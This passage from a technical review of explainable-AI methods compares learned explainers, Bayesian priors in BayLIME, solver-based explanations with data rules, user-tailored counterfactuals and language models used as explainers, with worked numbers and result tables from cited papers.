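The advantage was less clear for ranking features, where blends did about as well as sampling alone, or better. On Yelp, blending for a fifth of the reviews raised the average rank correlation with the compute-intensive explanations from 0.2 to just over 0.3, which is still low.

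In a deletion test with blending used for 60% of the Yelp reviews, removing the top-ranked 30% of words reduced the classifier's accuracy nearly as much as it did with the more compute-intensive explanations.

### A fitted weight compared with a hand-set precision

If the errors of the learned and sampled explanations are unrelated and average zero, the fitted weight approaches

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+p^2}$$

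where $s^2$ is the mean squared error of the sampled explanation and $p^2$ that of the learned one. This is BayLIME's one-feature prior weight with a prior precision $\lambda$ of $1/p^2$. The two methods therefore agree when $\lambda$ reflects the prior's actual error. Zhao and colleagues' counts of feature maps, classes or neighbours don't measure that error.

Fitting $w$ also makes a moderately harmful prior easier to detect. On a single input, the prior's error looks much like sampling noise, but over hundreds of held-out inputs the noise averages out and the error remains. A user could fit $w$ for other priors too, such as Grad-CAM heat maps, by treating the rescaled heat map as $L$.

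However, a fitted $w$ depends on the number of queries used to fit it. Suppose that $p^2$ and $s^2$ are both 0.02 at 100 queries, so $w$ is 0.5. With 400 queries, $s^2$ falls to 0.005 and the best weight is 0.2. Keeping the old weight gives a squared error of 0.0063, compared with 0.005 from the samples alone. BayLIME with a $\lambda$ of 50 would adjust its weight automatically. A user who expects the number of queries to vary should use the held-out inputs to estimate $p^2$ and set $\lambda$ from that.

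The single $w$ is also the same for all features, whereas BayLIME's update puts more weight on the prior for combinations of features that the samples barely cover. And $w$ is only right on average for its group, so a badly wrong learned explanation that the reliability signal doesn't flag gets the same weight as the good ones.

### What the training costs

On Adult, averaging 12 random orders takes 145 queries per explanation, so explaining the 2,000 training inputs takes 290,000. Fitting $w$ takes another 177,000, because each of the 1,000 held-out inputs requires both a reference explanation and a 32-query explanation to blend. If half of the later inputs keep their learned explanation, the average falls from 145 queries per input to 17. Ignoring any difference in accuracy, the system then saves queries overall only after about 3,600 explanations, so ordinary sampling is the better choice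 for a few hundred.

*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) learns patterns instead of attributions. It queries a classifier on synthetic inputs once, then uses a topic model, a method designed to find themes in documents, to find combinations of feature values that go with each class. To explain a new prediction, it finds the patterns that the input matches. The paper reports that this is 30 to 40 times faster than SHAP or LIME on tabular data. The method needs only one query to get the new input's class, but it can't confirm that the matched pattern caused the prediction without further queries.

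### Learned explainers for large models

Learned explainers could save the most time on large language models, where every query is slow. But most recent systems are fast because they read the model's internal values, so they aren't black-box explainers.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explains a language model's output using attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own weights, and averaging them gives unreliable explanations. The paper's method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head from the effects of hiding random parts of the text. It then scores each part of a new text by adding up its attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient.

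Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 perturbed samples each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Each explanation then took less than half as long as a single run and was about as good as a new surrogate fitted to many samples. Such a surrogate needs at least 32 runs, so AT2 saves computation overall after about 2,000 explanations. It worked nearly as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on general instructions instead of the task being tested, so training it once may be enough for several tasks.

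*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Seq2SHAP, an explainer for models that answer questions about pictures. It predicts how strongly each part of the picture and question pulls the answer towards the one the model would give without seeing the picture. Seq2SHAP takes the values in the model's middle layer as input and is trained on Kernel SHAP explanations that use 512 samples each.

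| Method | Seconds per explanation | Correlation on POPE | Correlation on VLind-Bench-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 1,500 samples | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 3.30 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.13 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

Seq2SHAP is 187 times faster than the reference, and its training data contained no POPE questions. But the correlations are for a score that combines all the attributions for one answer, and part of the training directly rewards getting this score right, so the correlations provide little evidence that the values for individual words and picture regions are accurate. POPE is also a weak test of generalisation because, like most of the training data, it uses yes/no questions about everyday photographs.

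The training set had nearly 10,000 examples, so preparing it took about five million runs of the model. At the speed in the table, those runs take about 22 hours on one graphics processor. Seq2SHAP saves time over 200-sample Kernel SHAP, which was slightly more accurate, only after about 25,000 explanations.

A language model can also learn to explain itself in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They then trained a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to predict whether the original model's answer would change if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. The copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 58.1% of the time after the same training to predict Qwen3-8B's answers.

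This gap is a problem for outsiders who can't fine-tune a copy of the model they want to explain, because they would have to train a different model on its answers, as Li and colleagues did with Llama. Even at 83.4% accuracy, about one prediction in six is wrong, and Li and colleagues warn that such explanations always need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The check is simple for a hint, because removing the hint and running the model again takes one query.

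### Unfamiliar inputs and updated models

Both reliability signals come from models trained on the same inputs as the explainer, so both can fail on an input unlike those in the training data. The 20 copies may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the error predictor may predict a small error because its training data contained no large errors of that kind. The fitted $w$ and the threshold are also reliable only if new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

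The black box's uncertainty could serve as a further signal. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured this uncertainty by how much predictions vary between a model's parts, such as the trees of a random forest. They propose using explanations that take little compute where uncertainty is low and more thorough ones where it is high. They tested whether noise in the input changed explanations less once they dropped the most uncertain half of the inputs. For a random forest on data about dried beans, the rank agreement between explanations with and without noise rose from 0.82 to 0.94. For LIME explanations of a neural network on wine data, it fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

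They did not test learned explainers, and the black box's uncertainty can differ from the explainer's. A black box trained on a million loans may be confident about an applicant unlike any of the 2,000 in the explainer's training set. The black box's uncertainty is probably more useful as an extra reason to take samples than as a reason to skip them.

Comparing the sum of the Shapley values with the total they must add up to also takes little compute. Seq2SHAP enforces this total by adding the same amount to every value, so its finished explanations always pass the check. The size of that adjustment is a more useful sign of error. If the raw values for three features add up to 0.7 and the required total is 0.4, each value has to fall by 0.1, which suggests that the explainer's estimates for this input are inaccurate. Errors that cancel out would go unnoticed.

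An update to the black box is harder to detect. An explainer that sees only the input will keep describing the old model, and its copies will agree with one another exactly as much as before. The learned explanations that the system keeps, like POEM's stored trees, reach the user without being tested on the current model. Blending offers some protection because the sampled part comes from the current model, but the old $w$ may now be too high.

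A user can check whether the old weight still works after an update by sampling fresh explanations for a few hundred randomly chosen inputs, including some that the system would normally keep, and fitting $w$ again. Suppose $p^2$ and $s^2$ were both 0.02 before the update, and $p^2$ has since risen to 0.08. The best weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and at the old weight the blend has a squared error of 0.025, worse than the 0.02 from sampling alone. The user can then use the fresh explanations to help retrain the explainer.

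## Knowledge about the data, the user and the world

A dermatologist's belief that the border of a mole matters for diagnosing cancer is evidence about the world, whereas a Grad-CAM heat map or a store of earlier explanations is evidence about the model. A classifier may never have learned that the border matters. An explanation method can still use knowledge about the world, for example to ignore inputs that could never occur or to describe a prediction in familiar terms. But the explanation may then describe what a sensible model would do instead of what the classifier does.

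*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with distinguishing plausibility, which means that an explanation appears reasonable to a human reader, from faithfulness, their word for fidelity. An explanation can have either one without the other.

### A sensible prior and a model that cheats

*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier that learned to detect a photographer's watermark instead of the horse. Most of the horse pictures in its training data had the watermark in the bottom left corner.

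Suppose someone uses BayLIME to explain one of a black-box model's predictions and, knowing what a horse looks like, chooses a prior that favours the horse. The coefficients in this example are invented.

| Feature | Samples alone | Prior mean | Blend, prior weight 0.3 | Blend, prior weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.50 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| Horse | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.215 | 0.325 |

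Once the prior weight exceeds about 0.43, the horse ranks first and the explanation hides the fault. The earlier test for conflict between prior and samples may not detect this. With a prior precision of 20 and a prior weight of 0.5, the gaps are 1.6 standard errors for the watermark and 1.7 for the horse, both under the usual threshold of 1.96.

Human judges would probably prefer the wrong explanation, but covering the watermark and querying the model again would expose the error at once.

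World knowledge provides some information about a model, because an accurate classifier has to use features that predict the answer, and experts often know which features do. But the watermark also predicted the answer in the training pictures, so high accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which cue the model uses. Measuring its accuracy on pictures of horses without watermarks would show whether it relies on the watermark.

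A prior of this kind can also be right about most predictions and still be a bad choice for an audit, because it is wrong where the model departs from common sense, and those are the predictions an auditor most wants to find. Fitting the prior's weight on held-out explanations, as with learned explainers, wouldn't solve this if the faults are rare, because the many ordinary predictions would still produce a high weight.

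If the model should use the horse but doesn't, the remedy is to change the model. Beckh and colleagues review methods that do this. In one, for skin-cancer screening, the developers penalised the model during training for relying on coloured patches that appeared beside the lesions in only one class. If an explanation had attributed the model's predictions to the lesions instead of the patches, the developers would have had no reason to correct the model.

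### Rules that exclude impossible inputs

Knowledge about the data is easier to use safely when it only restricts which inputs are considered. In the solver checks described earlier, a single impossible input, such as a husband recorded as "never married", was enough to rule out a sufficient explanation.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the solver a set of rules $\varphi$ about the data. A set of features $S$ is now sufficient if

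$$\forall x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(\varphi(x) \Rightarrow f(x) = c\bigr)$$

so an input that breaks a rule no longer counts as a counterexample.

One example is a small income model that predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any other man who isn't recorded as a husband, and a high income for everyone else. It predicts a low income for a separated man recorded as "not in family". Without rules, the explanation needs his sex, relationship and marital status, because the same man would get a high income if he were married. With the added rule that every man recorded as "not in family" is separated, his marital status follows from the other two features, so the explanation needs only his sex and relationship.

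The rule instead lengthens *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of features whose change could alter the prediction. Without the rule, changing the man's status to "married" is enough. With it, a married man outside a family is impossible, so his relationship has to change too. The longer explanation is more useful because it describes a person who could exist.

Yu and colleagues extract the rules automatically. They remove the column with the model's target, pick a value of one remaining feature, and have a solver list the shortest conditions that always imply it in the training data. One resulting rule is "husband implies married." The rule about separated men comes from a table of only six people and is false for any bachelor who lives alone. The shortened explanation still holds for him because the model also predicts a low income for him. But it is false for a married man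 who lives apart from his wife, because the model would predict a high income for him.

The rules were more reliable on real datasets, where the average rule held for about 99% of the rows not used to extract the rules. But there were an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, each with up to five conditions. If each rule fails for 0.9% of new rows, a new row violates about 18 rules on average, though a few unusual rows may account for most of the failures.

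A solver can prove anything about an input that breaks the rules $\varphi$. If the features in $S$ contradict $\varphi$, no permitted input matches them, so no counterexample can exist and every explanation passes. The paper's theory assumes that the input satisfies the rules, so a tool should test each new input against them and discard any rule the input breaks.

### What the rules did to explanations

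Yu and colleagues used 62 versions of 24 public datasets and three kinds of model: ordered lists of rules, boosted trees and small neural networks with binary weights. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees on four datasets.

| Dataset | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
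| COMPAS | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

For neural networks on the income data, sufficient explanations shrank from 7.51 to 3.00 features. Extracting the rules took under 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets. The rules made little difference to the time per explanation for boosted trees (82 milliseconds against 80).

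They then measured how often the quick explainers gave correct explanations, with and without the rules.

| Explainer | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The two measurements used the same explanations and differed only in the standard, so many of the failures that the earlier solver studies found came from inputs that probably never occur. Anchors still failed more than a quarter of the time.

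The ranking of the explainers is less informative because, for LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose sign supported the prediction. This list can be long, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations contained features that the solver could remove.

Rules can also produce an explanation that is correct but very misleading about the model. In another of their examples, a model has three yes/no features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the explanation without rules is that $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Suppose that in this data $a$ and $b$ are always 1 when $c$ is 0. Then "$c$ is 0" becomes a minimal sufficient explanation on its own, because of this pattern in the data. A reader who took it to describe how the model works would think that a 0 for $c$ counts towards an output of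 1, when it can only count against it.

Yu and colleagues partly remedy this with a procedure that finds a minimal set of rules on which an explanation depends. The procedure tries removing each rule in turn and keeps the rule only if the proof fails without it. A reader can then reject an explanation that depends on a dubious rule. In the three-feature example, seeing the rule would also make clear why $c$ appears.

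Leaving out impossible inputs is reasonable when explaining decisions about real people. It is riskier in a security review, because a typing error or an attacker can easily produce such an input, for example a record of a married bachelor.

### Explanations in terms the user knows

A correct explanation can still be useless to its reader. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whom a model predicts to be at risk of diabetes. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, such as "decrease your blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and increase your carbohydrate by 50 g". A patient who thinks in terms of weight and exercise would find "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg" more useful.

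Their method, KICE, looks for the second kind of answer by adding a cost for changing unfamiliar features. For an input $x$, it minimises

$$\lVert x - e\rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_{i \notin E} (x_i - e_i)^2$$

over all inputs $e$ that the model puts in a different class. $E$ is the set of features the user knows, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly to avoid the others. Suppose that changing an unfamiliar feature by 1 would alter the prediction, and so would changing a familiar one by 1.5. The costs are $1 + \kappa$ and 2.25, so KICE chooses the familiar change if $\kappa$ is above 1.25.

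KICE queries the black box at random points in a growing region around the input until the model assigns one a different class. The region is an ellipsoid that extends $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ times as far along the familiar features as along the others, or about 2.6 times when $\kappa$ is 6.

Jeyasothy and colleagues compared it with two extremes, the nearest counterfactual of any kind and the nearest one that changes only familiar features. These are the average squared distances on breast cancer data, with $\kappa$ set to 6.

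| Counterfactual | Total change | Change in unfamiliar features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of any kind | 8.82 | 7.27 |
| KICE | 10.74 | 1.25 |
| Familiar features only | 22.42 | 0 |

KICE removed most of the change in unfamiliar features but increased the total change by 22%. The strict version needed more than twice the change and found no counterfactual for 11% of the inputs. The averages exclude those inputs.

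No real users took part. Jeyasothy and colleagues treated the features in a shallow decision tree as the ones a user would know, and they picked $\kappa$ to give interesting results. For KICE, it is still unknown whether patients understand or follow such advice better.

The user's knowledge can't make a KICE explanation false, because KICE accepts a candidate only if the model gives it a different class. It only determines which of many true counterfactuals the user sees. Jeyasothy and colleagues propose the same kind of penalty on unfamiliar features for surrogates, where the risk is greater because the penalty could remove the feature that matters most to the model and leave a surrogate that is easy to read but wrong.

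They also describe the opposite penalty, which applies to features the user already knows. A cardiologist may learn little from hearing that blood pressure mattered, and more from features she didn't expect. With this penalty, the explanation would have shown the watermark.

### Imprecise knowledge as a guide to a search

An expert's guess about which features matter can also guide a search in which the explainer scores each result on the model. In *Sparseness-optimized feature importance with prior knowledge and reinforcement learning-powered optimization*, Napoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) do this with a method called SOFI-P, which ranks features so that removing them in order reduces the model's performance as fast as possible. They call such a ranking *sparse* because the top few features account for most of the performance.

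A feature ranking is sparser if removing its first feature lowers the model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60 than if removing that feature lowers it only to 0.88 and it takes removing the second as well to reach 0.60. Because performance is measured over many inputs, the ranking describes the model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

With 20 features there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible rankings, too many for the explainer to try them all. The earlier version, SOFI, improved one ranking step by step and could get stuck at a mediocre one. SOFI-P swaps features at random, with probabilities that start from the expert's opinion. Reinforcement learning then adjusts these probabilities during the search, making choices that improve the score more likely.

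On 40 structured classification datasets, SOFI-P gave sparser explanations than state-of-the-art explainers, but this comparison favours SOFI-P because it optimises for sparsity. The more informative result comes from tests with parts of the method removed, where prior knowledge helped the search even when it was imprecise.

The expert's opinion doesn't enter the score, so a prior that favoured the horse over the watermark would slow the search without making the horse look important. The search could still stop too early, at a ranking close to the expert's. Running it again from a prior with the opposite ranking would be a simple check for this.

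### Language models as explainers

Language models contain a lot of knowledge about the world, so several groups have used them to explain other models. Zhou, Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4o's explanations of a classifier in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (June 2026). The classifier labels medical studies by whether they used rigorous methods. GPT-4o selected tokens (words or word fragments) to mask, was given the resulting changes in the classifier's output, and then assigned each token an importance score.

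Every word was first masked separately, then 10 to 30 combinations of words were masked in each of ten rounds. One version of the instructions gave GPT-4o only the positions of the words. The other also included the words themselves and the criteria that human reviewers use to judge rigour.

The comparison covered 200 studies. The score is the average change in probability, in the direction the explanation predicts, as the top-ranked words are removed. Integrated gradients, one of the methods in the table, sums the network's gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one.

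| Explainer | Score | Correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o, words and criteria | 0.029 | 0.004 |

GPT-4o had plenty of evidence, since it made 500 to 700 queries for a typical study of about 400 words and fragments, while SHAP needed only 86 for a text of 512. GPT-4o was the slowest method and cost about $1 per study.

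GPT-4o's weak step was probably turning hundreds of results into scores. World knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the model did just as badly when it couldn't see the words. A linear regression can calculate the scores exactly and with very little computation, so it might work better to let the language model choose the masks and use a regression for the scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the result is poor evidence of what current models can do on the same task. They also tried only one general strategy for the instructions and gave no worked examples.

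Examples may not be enough for language models to explain another model accurately. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027; presented in July 2026) used linear models, for which each feature's true contribution can be calculated. The language models did not recover these contributions consistently. They were comparable with LIME when they saw a few examples, but further examples left their performance unchanged or made it worse.

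Giving a language model the feature attributions works much better than asking it to produce them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), language models that received a ranking of features reproduced it perfectly whenever their output had the right format. Without one, their rankings matched SHAP's less well. According to the paper, this is because they infer importance from the prompt and from general knowledge of the field. It concludes that they are no substitute for SHAP. A language model asked why a bank's model refused a loan will probably mention income and debt, and its answer would be just as fluent if the bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode.

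### Ratings from a language model as a prior

A language model's answers could also serve as a prior that the samples can correct. The closest evidence comes from *feature selection*, where a statistician chooses which of many features to include in a new model. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) studies what happens when a language model rates the features and some ratings are wrong.

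LLM-Lasso is a linear regression that penalises a feature less if a language model rated it as important. It was tested in simulations with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, and with ratings of controlled quality. With poor to moderate ratings, its error reached 1.64 times that of the same regression without ratings. In one setting with mediocre ratings and 100 data points, it included 35.6% of the irrelevant features that had the top rating and none of the relevant features that had the lowest.

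LLM-Lasso does have a safeguard, since it uses cross-validation to decide how far to trust the ratings. Skinner and colleagues suspect that moderately good ratings mislead this step. Their alternative sets the prior probability that feature $j$ matters to

$$\theta_j = s\,\frac{r_j^{\eta}}{\text{average of } r^{\eta}}$$

where $r_j$ is the rating, $s$ is the share of features expected to matter, and $\eta$ is how much the ratings count. With two features rated 1 and 4, setting $\eta$ to 1 makes the second four times as likely to matter as the first. Setting it to 0 makes them equal and discards the ratings. The method puts half of its prior probability on 0 and lets the data decide.

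This did about as well as having no ratings when the ratings were random, but good ratings cut the error to about a quarter in the simulation with 100 data points.

GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, also rated over 1,000 features for predicting kidney injury after heart surgery. The patient data were unpublished, so GPT-5.2 couldn't have seen them in training. Across five groups of 163 to 265 patients, the ratings reduced the prediction error of one standard method by 5% on average. Asking GPT-5.2 for the probabilities directly, instead of ratings from 1 to 5, increased that method's error in every group.

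An explainer could use this safeguard too, but may not be as successful. Skinner and colleagues wanted to know which features predict kidney injury, and medical knowledge is directly relevant to that question. An explainer has to identify the features a particular model uses, and GPT-5.2's ratings are evidence about that only to the extent that the model being explained has learned the same medical knowledge.

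### Is it cheating to choose a prior that looks good?

Zhao and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, call this "cheating".

For BayLIME, the arithmetic supports them. A user who has seen the sampled estimate $b$ and wants the final coefficient to be $t$ can set the prior mean to

$$\mu_0 = \frac{t-(1-w)\,b}{w}$$

With a prior weight of 0.3, the prior mean has to be −1.17 to remove the watermark from the explanation. Any other result can be produced by choosing a different prior mean, so an explanation whose prior was chosen to give a particular result contains no information about the model.

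A prior that extreme would be easy to spot, since it lies about six standard errors from the samples if the prior precision is 20. It is harder to detect someone who tries five reasonable priors and reports the explanation they like best. Each prior may be defensible by itself, but choosing between them by their results introduces bias. Fixing the prior before taking any samples prevents this, and so does showing all five results.

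An explanation can be fitted to a user without cheating. In Marques-Silva's four-feature example, features 2 and 4 form a minimal sufficient explanation, and so do features 1 and 2. Either pair can be shown, depending on which the user understands better, because the solver has proved both. The same goes for KICE's counterfactuals. In these cases, unlike that of the rigged prior, the model's behaviour determines whether an explanation is true, and the user's preferences determine only which true explanation to show.

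A true explanation can mislead if whoever selects it has a reason to hide others. Suppose a bank's model would approve a rejected applicant if she either earned $5,000 more or lived across the river. If the bank always shows the income explanation, it tells her something true and useful but conceals what might be illegal discrimination.

Explanations fitted to the user are acceptable for advising someone on how to get a different decision, for teaching, and for putting a verified result into familiar words. They are a bad basis for finding faults in a model, deciding whether to deploy it, or settling a dispute about why it made a decision. An applicant who wants advice now may later want grounds for an appeal, so the bank should also give her the nearest counterfactual of any kind, which takes one more search.
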